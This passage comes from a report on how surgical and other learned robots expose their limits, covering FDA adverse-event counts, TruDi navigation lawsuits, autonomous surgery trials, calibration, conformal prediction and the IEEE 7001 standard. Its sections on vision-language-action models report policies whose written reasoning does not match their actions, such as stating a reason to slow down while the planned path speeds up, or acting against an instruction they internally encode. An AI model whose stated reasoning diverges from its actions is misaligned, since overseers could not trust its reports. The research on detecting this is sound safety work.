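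| Type of event | Reports |
|---|---|
| Death | 144 (1.4%) |
| Injury | 1,391 (13.1%) |
| Malfunction | 8,061 (75.9%) |
| Other or not stated | 1,028 (9.7%) |
| Total | 10,624 |

From 2007, reports of injury or death stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations. A report of a death doesn't mean the robot caused it. Alemzadeh and colleagues read 86 death reports and found that half listed the inherent risks of surgery as the cause, while almost a third listed no cause. Malfunctions were much more common in the 410 injury reports they read, appearing in 62%.

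The most common specific malfunction, with 1,557 reports, was a burnt or broken piece of an instrument falling into the patient. In another 1,078 reports, instruments moved without a command, failed to work or were not recognised by the system. The robot can detect some faults itself, then stops and shows an error code. These system errors, together with lost or blurred video, made up 7% of reports but 59% of the cases in which the team switched to another surgical technique.

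A surgeon's mental model has to include what to do after the robot fails, since knowing that it has failed may not be enough. The study of petrochemical operators found the same. In one chest or heart operation, an electronic part broke and the robot stopped with an error that a restart could not clear. The surgeon worked the camera by hand instead of abandoning the robotic approach. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide that holds the surgical space open leaked out, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues list poor training in handling such errors among the causes.

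The true number of malfunctions is probably much higher than the database shows. Makers and distributors, who must report by law, submitted about 98% of the reports, and only 2% were voluntary. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains that hospitals must report too, while doctors and patients may choose to. Makers can't report faults they haven't been told about. The database contains malfunctions for 0.46% of operations, but hospitals that studied their own robots found malfunctions in an average of 3%. If that average held nationwide, there would have been about 52,000 malfunctions, and the database would have captured only 15% of them.

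Changes in reporting can also look like changes in safety. In 2013 the rate of reports reached about 1,000 per 100,000 operations, up from an average of 550 between 2004 and 2011. But the maker had changed its reporting practices in 2012, and the FDA and the press had raised concerns about robotic surgery in early 2013.

A single national rate would mislead surgeons even if every hospital reported every event. Between 2007 and 2013, there were 52 reported deaths per 100,000 robotic heart, chest, head and neck operations, compared with six per 100,000 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Much of the difference may come from the danger of the operations themselves, so it doesn't show that the robot was less reliable in the first group. Newer figures also vary by type of robot. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues,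 2024) found 521 reports on hip-replacement robots from 2017 to 2021, and 56% of the events were hardware failures during surgery.

### The TruDi navigation system

A navigation system shows the surgeon where the instruments are inside the patient but doesn't move them, so a wrong position on the screen can lead even a skilled surgeon to the wrong place. TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery, which takes place close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries. In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added artificial intelligence to TruDi. The software used machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon had chosen.

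Reuters' 2026 investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted the reports the FDA had received about TruDi. In the three years or so before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which described injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had given surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. The FDA has not confirmed any of the reports and warns that they cannot establish a cause.

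Two patients who had strokes after sinus surgery sued in Texas. The same surgeon operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Both suits allege that TruDi's AI contributed to damage to a carotid artery. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Fernihough's suit alleges that the surgeon had warned Acclarent about unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations or establish whether the surgeon gave the warning. Even if the 80% figure is right, it is hard to interpret without knowing what the company was measuring.

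Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, which were ongoing when Reuters published its report. It says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury. Integra says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

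The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) confirms one fault in the displayed position: the screen could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The notice lists leaks of cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the base of the skull among the possible results. Acclarent told customers in September 2023 to stop using the affected curettes with TruDi until they had installed new software. The FDA gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention AI. The recall doesn't explain the two strokes, because it concerns curettes and both patients had their sinus openings widened with a balloon.

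The number of reports per year rose about ninefold, but this doesn't show that AI made TruDi less safe. Comparing the risk would require knowing how many operations surgeons performed with each version. If use also grew ninefold, the rate of reports per operation did not change. Publicity or a change in the company's reporting could also have affected the number, as with surgical robots in 2013. The AI features that Acclarent described concern anatomy and routes, whereas most of the injury reports concern the position of instruments. Instrument tracking could fail without any error in the AI.

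It is also unclear what the surgeon expected of the system. He had consulted for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. That work could have made him unusually familiar with the system's limits or unusually confident in it. If he did warn the company and still used TruDi, he relied on a system he had reason to doubt.

### SRT-H: instructions in plain language

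*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that cut tissue on its own while performing part of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs. The team, led from Johns Hopkins University, used da Vinci hardware but replaced the surgeon's commands with two neural networks. One chooses the next step, and the other moves the arms.

The networks learned by copying people. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for the same operation, contains more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, divided into 17 tasks such as grasping the gallbladder, placing clips and cutting. In some demonstrations, people deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for example by missing a grasp, and then showed it how to recover.

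*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains how the trained system works. Every three seconds, the first network looks at the five latest images from the main camera and produces three outputs:

- the next task, such as "grab gallbladder";
- a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself;
- a correction, such as "move right arm to the right".

The second network receives the correction if the flag is "yes" and the task otherwise. It combines this instruction with images from the main camera and the robot's wrist cameras, and generates about two seconds of movement.

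The robot completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders that were not used in its training. People loaded clips and changed tools but did not otherwise intervene. The robot made mistakes and recovered from them. In one example on the team's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier moved toward two tubes at once, and the first network redirected it to one. The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother.

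Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. Long operations are also harder because errors accumulate. If each task succeeded 99% of the time, independently, a sequence of 17 would succeed only 84% of the time. Raising that to 99% would require each task to succeed about 99.94% of the time. The ability to recover from errors therefore matters more than a small improvement in any one task.

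The tests covered only the clipping and cutting phase. Nordqvist, like many others, says the robot completed "a gallbladder-removal procedure", although he makes clear that this was outside a living body. A patient who read this might assume that the robot had also separated the gallbladder from the liver. The organs didn't bleed or move with breathing, though the team stained some tissue with red dye to imitate blood.

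A surgeon could correct the robot by speaking to it, because the second network already acts on plain-language instructions. For example, the surgeon could replace "place second clip" with "move the left gripper closer to me". The team wants to use these corrections to train the system further. But nobody corrected the robot in the eight tests, so the results don't show whether a surgeon would notice a mistake and phrase a correction in time.

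The instructions also show the surgeon the robot's current goal, as the lit boxes in the R5 display do. They don't give the robot's reasons or the likely result, and they may be wrong. The first network chose the right task 97% of the time, set the flag correctly 95% of the time and chose the right correction 70% of the time. At one decision every three seconds, 97% accuracy means about three wrong task instructions in five minutes. Some of these may be harmless, for instance if the network moves to the next task a moment early.

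### From pig organs to live animals

In 2026 Yee and colleagues in Seoul attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained a policy on these demonstrations and tested it on four other live rabbits, giving it control of two robot arms and an electrosurgical instrument, which cuts with electric current.

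The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, after 15 to 34 seconds of control in each. In the fourth, an arm had started in an awkward position and a safety program stopped it before the policy could act, so the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week. This goes further than SRT-H because the tissue was alive and the policy cut it with electric current, but three successes are too few to estimate reliability.

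The policy required the current phase of the operation as input, with four possibilities: approaching with the grasper, lifting the appendix, approaching with the cutter, or cutting. A separate network was meant to identify the phase from video, but its answer matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, about as often as a random guess among four options. The system therefore relied on the surgeon to supply the phase by pressing a key. The surgeon could also take back control at any moment. In earlier simulations, replacing the correct phase with a network's estimate had reduced the share of successful approaches from 81% to 25%. A display based on such estimates would have given the surgeon a confident but usually wrong account of the robot's progress.

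Before handing over control, the surgeon used six measurements to compare the instruments' positions with those in the demonstrations. All six were within the usual range for the first rabbit, but only four were for the second and third. The policy still succeeded. A surgeon who saw this many times might learn to ignore the check, just as operators learn to ignore false alarms, even if unusual starting positions are riskier.

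The simulations also showed that accuracy figures can mislead people choosing a robot. The version of the policy that a maker could truthfully advertise as the most accurate was by far the most dangerous. Yee and colleagues compared versions by how closely they predicted a surgeon's recorded movements. As they let more of the image-processing network adapt during training, the average error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of trials in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

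Other researchers have given robots the less risky job of holding the camera. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) describes a policy that follows spoken instructions. The researchers tried each of six instructions ten times. The robot always succeeded at focusing, showing an overview and stopping. It succeeded eight times out of ten at both finding and following an instrument's tip, but only five times at levelling the horizon. The overall success rate of 85% doesn't show these differences. A surgeon who knew the separate figures could leave the camera to the robot for an overview and level the picture by hand.

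### What surgeons and patients trust

These experiments show what robots can do, but they reveal little about whether surgeons trust them appropriately. Yee and colleagues, for example, did not measure the surgeon's trust. They could have asked the surgeon beforehand to predict where the policy would fail, then recorded each takeover and whether it was necessary.

Hospital records are a poor measure of surgeons' trust in robots. Teams abandoned the robot in 780 of the events that Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed, but 462 of those cases involved a system error or a problem with the picture, so the surgeon may have had no choice. The records also leave out the many occasions when a surgeon had doubts but carried on.

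A better comparison would keep the surgeon the same and change the assistant. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* does this on artificial organs, with one surgeon working with an autonomous system and with three kinds of human assistant, including an expert who has long worked with that surgeon. The aim is to compare skill, but the same set-up could test trust by recording whether the surgeon corrects the machine more often than a person who performs equally well. That test would need more than one surgeon, since one surgeon's habits could explain the result.

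An anaesthetised patient, by contrast, can't monitor the robot or take over. Patients rely on the robot by agreeing to the operation, based on what the hospital, the maker and the news have said. In July 2026 the New York Sun published Curl's *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*. The subheading explains that human surgeons controlled the robots remotely. Someone who read only the headline could refuse a da Vinci operation for fear of a machine acting alone, or agree to one believing that the robot would make up for an inexperienced surgeon. Either patient would misunderstand a level 1 robot, with which the surgeon's skill still matters a great deal.

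A hospital could correct this by telling patients who or what will make each cut before asking for their consent. It could also tell them how many such operations the surgeon has done with that robot. Nordqvist reports that a 2026 white paper on AI liability in surgery calls for clearer standards on informed consent.

### What a surgeon can inspect today

A surgeon operating a teleoperated robot has good information on some of the six inspection items, mainly because the robot has no goals of its own. When the robot runs a learned policy, the surgeon needs it to supply more of that information.

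| Inspection item | Teleoperated robot | SRT-H and the Seoul robot |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The surgeon directs every movement; advertised software features may be missing from FDA summaries | Tests on one part of an operation or one procedure, in animals or their organs |
| Goals | The surgeon's own | SRT-H produces its next task in words; the Seoul surgeon sets the phase |
| Progress towards goals | Visible in the camera picture | SRT-H's current task is usually right; the Seoul robot's own estimate of the phase was usually wrong |
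| Sensory inputs | A three-dimensional picture; force only with some instruments | Camera images; in Seoul, also a comparison of the starting position with the demonstrations |
| Reliability | National counts that miss many malfunctions | Eight out of eight, and three out of four |
| Unexpected events | Error codes for faults that the robot detects | SRT-H flags its need for a correction, with 95% accuracy |

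For both kinds of robot, the evidence is weakest on reliability. A surgeon would want to know how often a given instrument fails on a given organ, but neither the FDA's counts nor a handful of animal trials can show this. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes some research systems that shift control between surgeon and robot according to how certain the robot is. This helps only if the robot is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong.

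Navigation systems such as TruDi need a separate check on their sensor data, because a wrong position may look normal on the screen. A surgeon can touch a landmark visible through the endoscope and see whether the screen shows the instrument there. This would catch an error that is present wherever the instrument is, but not one that appears only later or deeper in the skull. After an injury, an investigator would need a record of the displayed position and independent evidence of the instrument's actual position.

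## Robots run by trained neural networks: can they report their own limits?

SRT-H, the robot that operated on pig gallbladders, outputs its next task in words, but many other learned policies convert camera images and instructions directly into movements. Unlike the search robot R5, these policies have no written plan that a display could highlight.

Makers can still try to get a trained neural network to report its limits. They can train the network to write a plan before the robot moves, calculate how likely the robot is to succeed, or have the network list several possible actions and ask a person to choose. Any of these reports can be wrong in ways a user would not notice.

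### From camera image to movement

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers take a model trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on demonstrations of robot tasks. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, describe one called DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated robot arm in five steps:

1. An image encoder converts the camera picture into tokens, the units of data that a language model processes.
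2. The language model takes in these tokens together with an instruction, such as "turn on the stove".
3. It writes a few sentences that name the objects in view and describe the next movement.
4. From the picture, the instruction and its own sentences, it produces ten small movements, each made up of seven numbers that control the arm.
5. The arm makes these movements, and the cycle starts again with a new picture.

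Other VLAs leave out the sentences and go straight to the movements.

The behaviour of DeepThinkVLA, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, depends on 2.9 billion numbers that it learned in training, and no programmer labelled any of them with a function such as "find the stove". Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, point out that engineers can inspect a traditional robot's control model, but have no principled way to find out why a VLA failed except by watching it. In their example, a policy put a can of soup into a basket on command, but put it on the floor when they moved the basket five centimetres to the left. A user who had watched the policy succeed many times would have had no reason to expect this failure.

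### A plan that people can read

DeepThinkVLA's closest equivalent to R5's lit boxes is the text it generates. For the stove task, this text gave the immediate goal as rotating the knob. A supervisor who reads this can stop the arm if the goal is wrong, or correct the text. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with another policy, in which rewriting the plan once per attempt using human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

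Correcting the text works only if the movements depend on it. A network could instead choose its movements from the picture and write plausible sentences that don't affect them. To test this, Trinh and colleagues put the wrong object into the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". The success rate fell by about 86 percentage points. They then kept the wrong instruction but replaced the network's written plan with the one it writes when the instruction is correct. This recovered 47.8 points and improved performance on all ten tasks.

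The plan therefore affects the movements, but correcting it reversed only a little over half of the drop in success. A shortfall of 38 points remained, whereas the researchers had predicted 5 to 15. The wrong instruction probably still influenced the arm directly. In those failed attempts, a supervisor who saw only the plan would have found nothing wrong with it.

The researchers chose ten tasks that share one scene, so the picture does not show which task the arm should do. Where the picture does show the task, the plan matters less. Anyone who can edit the plan's text can correct the robot or misdirect it, so makers need to control who has that access.

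### When the words and the movements disagree

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call a policy's reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the policy chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, but users who rely on it to predict the robot's behaviour need it to be faithful.

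One study tested policies for self-driving cars that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then produce a path. Another AI model, Gemini, checked whether these steps agreed with the scene and with each other. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, a policy trained only on demonstrations passed every check 27.7% of the time. Further training that rewarded accurate driving raised this to 43.4%. When the training also rewarded consistency, the figure rose to 61.4%, so the policy's account still failed at least one check in almost four scenes out of ten. The error in the predicted path was about 4% larger than with the accuracy reward alone.

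The disagreements between reason and path could be dangerous. The researchers edited hazards, such as a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes. In one scene, the policy trained for accuracy generated a reason to slow down but a path that sped up. Another policy, Alpamayo 1.5, generated a reason to yield but a path that steered without braking. The policy trained for consistency produced both a suitable reason and a suitable path in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. That is about five scenes against three, which is weak evidence that the training helps with rare hazards.

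A perfect score on these checks would not prove that an explanation is faithful either. As Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, a policy could choose its path from the picture without using the text, then write a justification that happens to fit. Consistency checks can expose some unfaithful explanations, but to show that an explanation is faithful, researchers have to change it and see whether the action changes, as Trinh and colleagues did.

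*Fast ECoT* (2025) tests dependence on the text differently, by making a policy act after it has written only part of its reasoning. The paper reports a notably low dependence score when the policy wrote no reasoning at all, which means its movement was already close to the one it chose after writing everything. The paper suggests this happened because developers had built the policy from an earlier model that acted without writing any reasoning.

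### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity instead of relying on its words. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as finding the causal mechanisms behind a model's output, and notes that researchers had done little of it on robots. Grant and colleagues have since applied it to five vision-language-action models in more than 420,000 trials, nearly all simulated.

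Their results give users reason not to assume that a robot is following the instruction on its screen. When they told a VLA called π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Given a blank instruction, another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 96% of the time on tasks where the scene showed what to do, but only 12% of the time on tasks where one scene could serve ten different goals. This fits the finding by Trinh and colleagues that text matters most when the picture doesn't make the goal clear.

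The networks' internal activity encoded the instructions they did not follow. A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from that activity with more than 99% accuracy. A display based on the same activity could correctly show "instruction: do not pick up the soup" while the arm picked up the soup.

Grant and colleagues also recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and copied it into the network during another. The robot reproduced the movements of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 trials, though the effect was much weaker in two of the other models. In a test on a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after making the recording. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials with the copied activity, but went to its new position without it.

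The part of the network that the researchers copied therefore seems to store a place rather than an object. If so, "I am picking up the soup" would be a misleading description of what that part does, and "I am moving to this spot" would be more accurate. However, they tested movements and instructions, not written explanations.

A different part of the network looks more promising for a display of goals. In four of the five models, editing the part that processes images and language made the robot pursue the right goal with no instruction, while random edits did not. That part therefore helps determine which goal the robot pursues. But when the researchers tried to identify π0.5's goal from it, they were right only 76.4% of the time, so a display based on it would light the wrong box about one time in four.

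Makers would also need to repeat such tests for each model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that models differ in how much a change of wording affects their actions. Its method can show whether language influences an action, but not whether the model interpreted it correctly.

### Confidence and calibration error

A user may not need to know why a robot chose a movement if the robot can report how likely it is to succeed. A robot's confidence is calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports an 80% chance of success, and likewise for every other percentage. The reported chance can change from task to task, unlike the error rates that researchers gave soldiers for their identification aids.

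Expected calibration error measures how far a robot falls short of this. Researchers group its attempts by reported confidence, find the gap between confidence and success in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups:

calibration error = Σ (attempts in group / all attempts) × |success rate − average confidence|

Suppose three robots each attempt ten tasks and succeed at seven. The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better for both measures.

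| Robot | Confidence and results | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on five tasks, three succeed; 60% on five tasks, four succeed | 0.25 | 0.265 |
| B | 70% on all ten tasks, seven succeed | 0 | 0.21 |
| C | 100% on five tasks, all succeed; 40% on five tasks, two succeed | 0 | 0.12 |

Robot A's calibration error is 0.25 (half of 0.3 plus half of 0.2). Its average confidence of 75% is close to its 70% success rate, but its reports would lead a user to rely on it for the wrong tasks. Robots B and C are both perfectly calibrated, but B's reports don't help a user choose between tasks, while C's let the user leave five tasks to the robot and supervise the other five. A low calibration error is therefore not enough to make a robot's reports useful.

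Ten tasks are also too few to judge a real robot's calibration. A perfectly calibrated robot that reported a 90% chance of success on each of five tasks would have an 8% chance of succeeding at three or fewer.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested 22 combinations of model and task set, with 500 simulated attempts for each. The models choose each part of a movement from a fixed list and give every option a probability. The researchers averaged the probabilities of the chosen options and treated the average as the robot's confidence that it would complete the task.

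This confidence figure was most reliable about halfway through a task. It was less reliable at the start, when the robot had seen little, and near the end, when it could stay high after the robot had failed. The figure measures how sure the policy is of its next movement, and a robot that has knocked over a bottle, for example, may still be very sure how to move its hand next.

Zollo and Zemel found that simple corrections improved calibration. Rewording each instruction in 20 ways and averaging the confidence across the versions reduced calibration error by up to about 40%. Adjusting the confidence separately for each part of the movement also worked better than a single adjustment, by almost 20% in some cases. But the method needs a policy that chooses from a list of options, and many newer policies generate movements differently. Zollo and Zemel warn that their results do not show that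 these robots would be safe outside a simulation.

### Detecting a failure in progress

A failure detector monitors a robot while it works so that the robot can stop or call for help. Zollo and Zemel mention two such detectors. SAFE, from 2025, uses a VLA's internal activity and aims to work across many tasks. The other needs examples of successful attempts but not failed ones.

They also sketch a detector of their own for a robot that puts a wine bottle on a rack. It would stop the robot if its confidence fell into the lowest 10% for that stage of the task while the robot was near or touching an object. In one attempt, confidence dropped before the robot reached the bottle and stayed low, and the robot knocked the bottle over. The rule could have prevented this. In another attempt, confidence fell below the threshold during a successful grasp, so the rule would have stopped the robot unnecessarily.

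The choice of threshold also limits how many failures such a rule can catch. If 20% of attempts fail and a check flags the least confident 10%, it can catch at most half of the failures, even with no false alarms. Flagging more attempts would catch more failures but also interrupt more successful attempts.

### Asking for help, with a guarantee

Instead of reporting one probability, a robot can list every action that might be right. If the list has one entry, the robot acts. If it has more, the robot asks a person to choose. A statistical method called conformal prediction determines how long the list must be to satisfy this guarantee:

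P(the right action is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the error rate the user will accept. Suppose a hospital sets ε at 0.1 for a robot that fetches things for patients. The makers take 99 past requests for which staff know the right action and, for each one, record the probability the robot's planner gave that action. They find the tenth-lowest of these probabilities, say 0.2. From then on, the set contains every action to which the planner gives a probability of at least 0.2.

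Suppose a patient asks for "my cup". If the planner gives 0.55 to the blue cup, 0.35 to the white cup and 0.10 to a glass, the set contains both cups, and the robot asks which one the patient means. If the planner gives the blue cup 0.85 and nothing else reaches 0.2, the robot fetches the blue cup without asking.

The method works because a new request that resembles the old ones is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, so it has only a 10% chance of being among the ten lowest, where the right action could miss the threshold. The planner's probabilities do not have to be calibrated, though poor ones produce longer lists and more questions.

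The guarantee depends on that resemblance. If the robot moves to a ward with different cups, or its makers retrain the planner, the old threshold may no longer give 90%, but the robot would keep reporting sets as before. Staff need to know which requests the makers used for calibration and when to repeat it.

The 90% is also an average. If 30% of requests come in poor light, the robot can meet the guarantee with sets that contain the right action 96% of the time in good light and 76% in poor light. The search robot's average accuracy hid its weakness in smoke in the same way.

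A user could also mistake the guarantee for a promise about the actions the robot takes alone. Over 1,000 requests, a 90% guarantee allows about 100 sets that omit the right action. If the robot acts alone on 400 requests and all 100 errors fall among them, a quarter of its unsupervised actions will be wrong. Makers should therefore report the error rate for those actions separately.

According to Zollo and Zemel, Ren and colleagues applied conformal prediction to robots in 2023 with KnowNo, a system for planners based on language models. A 2026 method by Yuan and colleagues also distinguishes between kinds of help. The robot can ask a question if the request is unclear, or ask a person to intervene in the movement if it doesn't know how to carry it out.

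A list suits a choice between two cups better than a continuous arm movement. For movements, Pagliarani and colleagues propose that a robot estimate its safety margin cautiously enough that the real margin is smaller in at most a chosen share of trials. The robot acts only if this estimate is above zero, and otherwise switches to a fallback. Suppose a movement presses on a patient with more than 40 newtons in at most 5% of trials. If the limit is 50 newtons, the estimated margin is 1 − 40/50 = 0.2, and the robot may proceed. If the limit is 30 newtons because the patient is frailer, the estimate is negative, and the robot uses the fallback. Pagliarani and colleagues have not tested the proposal on a robot.

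### Do people rely better on a robot that reports its confidence?

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, had 155 people guide a simulated robot past craters. Participants could drive the robot themselves or let it drive itself. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". This report came from 100 simulated runs of the task for some participants, while the researchers chose it at random for others.

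Participants lost the robot significantly less often with the simulation-based reports than with no report. They also abandoned more tasks, perhaps because they took a low rating to mean that the task was hard. They did more of the driving when the robot reported low confidence and less when it reported high confidence, but they tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate. Inaccurate reports could therefore make users' decisions worse.

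Participants' trust ratings hardly changed. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes a similar result from a simulated delivery task, where the same kind of report increased trust only slightly. According to the paper, this suggests that people had adjusted their expectations to the robot's real ability, rather than simply trusting it more because it gave a report.

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested which information helps people predict whether a learned policy will succeed. The 101 people in their analysis considered 16 household tasks and watched a video of a robot succeeding or failing at each. Before the video, they might see the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, or the same facts about a similar task. Most participants rated all four kinds of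 information as useful, but only the estimated success rate made their predictions more accurate, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time.

That result is modest, because the robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average, and someone who expected success every time would have predicted slightly better. The comparison is rough, since the researchers counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. The "estimates" were the robots' real success rates, presented as if the robots had calculated them, so a real self-assessment would probably be less accurate.

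The quality of the self-assessment seems to matter more than whether the machine gives one. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested people working with two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time. One used the probability of its chosen label as its confidence, and the other used a second network trained to predict whether the label was correct. Both asked for help when their confidence was low. In the first round, participants reported about 34% more trust in the classifier with the second network.

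Participants also made fewer mistakes about when to step in, and the teams' performance improved by about 5%. These results are better evidence of calibration than the increase in trust. But each round had only eight participants, and mislabelling a photograph is much less serious than a robot's mistake on a ward.

Reported confidence can also affect how people judge themselves. In a randomised experiment with AI decision aids, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and that this effect could last after the AI was gone. The shift made most people's self-assessment less accurate. An operator who has worked with a robot that reports high confidence may therefore be overconfident when taking over from it.

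A report given before a task can also become outdated during the task. Conlon and colleagues warn that in a long or complex task, an early assessment could lead people to push a robot beyond its abilities. They plan to develop assessments that the robot updates as it works.

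## Records and tests for inspectors: the IEEE 7001 standard and the robot event recorder

A robot that updates its reported confidence as it works can help the person beside it, but the screen may be blank by the time an accident investigator arrives. Users need a short, current account they can act on. Investigators need the sequence of what the robot sensed and did in the minutes before the accident, and which software it was running. Safety certifiers assess a robot before any accident, so they need test results and design documents, which a display of the robot's current task doesn't contain.

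The boxes on R5's display light up and then fade, so if R5 ran into someone, an investigator who arrived an hour later would learn nothing from the screen. A display can also be wrong. Patriot's screens showed a destroyed missile after the interceptors had hit the F/A-18, and only outside evidence could correct the error. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes delivering a vehicle's explanations either one at a time, as the software generates them, or all at once to accident investigators, as a time-stamped log.

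### What IEEE 7001 requires

IEEE 7001 is a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which they helped to write. The draft lists five groups to whom a system should be transparent: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. To award a level, an assessor checks whether the system has the feature that the level requires.

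The table summarises the levels for users and investigators of robots. Its level 5 entry for users comes from *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), which reports that the user levels did not change significantly between the draft and the published standard.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the scene around the robot before and during an accident |
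| 2 | An interactive simulation or visual guide | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements, with dates and times |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if...?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

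For certifiers, the lowest level requires a technical specification and other documents that show how the maker tested the system. Higher levels can include a simulation of the robot, its source code and everything needed to repeat the tests. If the system learns, certifiers also need to know what its training data contained and where the data came from. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the example of robot taxis that repeatedly fail to hand over to a human operator in certain places. In that case, auditors might need to know why the developers included or changed particular training data.

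A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for only one group, so a weapon with a good manual and no recorder could comply. Winfield and colleagues say it would be misleading to call a system "compliant" without giving its level for each group. The standard does not set the level a given robot needs. Winfield and colleagues recommend deciding this through an ethical risk assessment, and work through the example of an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner, which needs only a manual and a visual guide for users, but a log of its decisions for investigators.

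None of the user levels in the table requires a reliability figure. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, identify further gaps in the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system. Doctors must be able to ask it "why?" and "what if?", but the assessment doesn't cover whether an answer matches the system's actual reasons, how confident the system is, or how far the answer applies to other cases. The standard's definition of transparency does require information to be truthful, but Winikoff and colleagues also want makers to show how they know it is.

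Designers have also questioned whether the levels are as testable as the standard intends. Schor and colleagues showed each of 22 designers one of the first three user levels, with an example about moderating online videos or scoring loan applicants. Four thought the level was appropriate, 11 thought it was appropriate under certain conditions, and seven thought it was not. One software engineer said he could not tell whether he had met level 1 without knowing who the users were and what they needed to know. None of the examples involved a robot, and a manual for trained soldiers might be easier to judge.

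### Patriot and SRT-H as examples

The standard applies to systems that can make decisions themselves, so a da Vinci robot under a surgeon's direct control would hardly qualify. Patriot and SRT-H, the robot that operated on pig gallbladders, both qualify. The scores below are rough estimates from the facts in earlier sections, and a real assessor would need the manuals and logs. The standard also did not exist in 2003.

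| Group | Patriot in 2003 | SRT-H |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 at most: training and procedures left out the known misclassifications | Below 3: it displays its next task in words but not its reasons |
| Certifiers | Probably 2: the Army had test results, which included misclassifications | Probably 2: its makers published the method, the tests and the training demonstrations |
| Investigators | Perhaps 2 with working recorders; 0 for the F/A-18, because the battalion's recorders were out of order | Up to 3, if a recorder stored its images, movements, tasks and corrections in a standard format |

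The separate scores show Patriot's main problem, that testers knew something the crews did not. They also show that a feature can be documented but missing on the day of the accident.

SRT-H could not reach level 4 for investigators, because its networks don't output reasons. A policy like DeepThinkVLA, which writes a plan before it moves, could appear to reach level 4 by saving that text, but the text explains only part of what the robot does. Investigators could therefore have a complete log of reasons and still not know why the robot acted. Winikoff and colleagues suggest running the system on hypothetical scenarios to see whether changing the stated reason changes the behaviour. To do this after an accident, investigators would need the recorded inputs and an exact copy of the software.

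### The ethical black box

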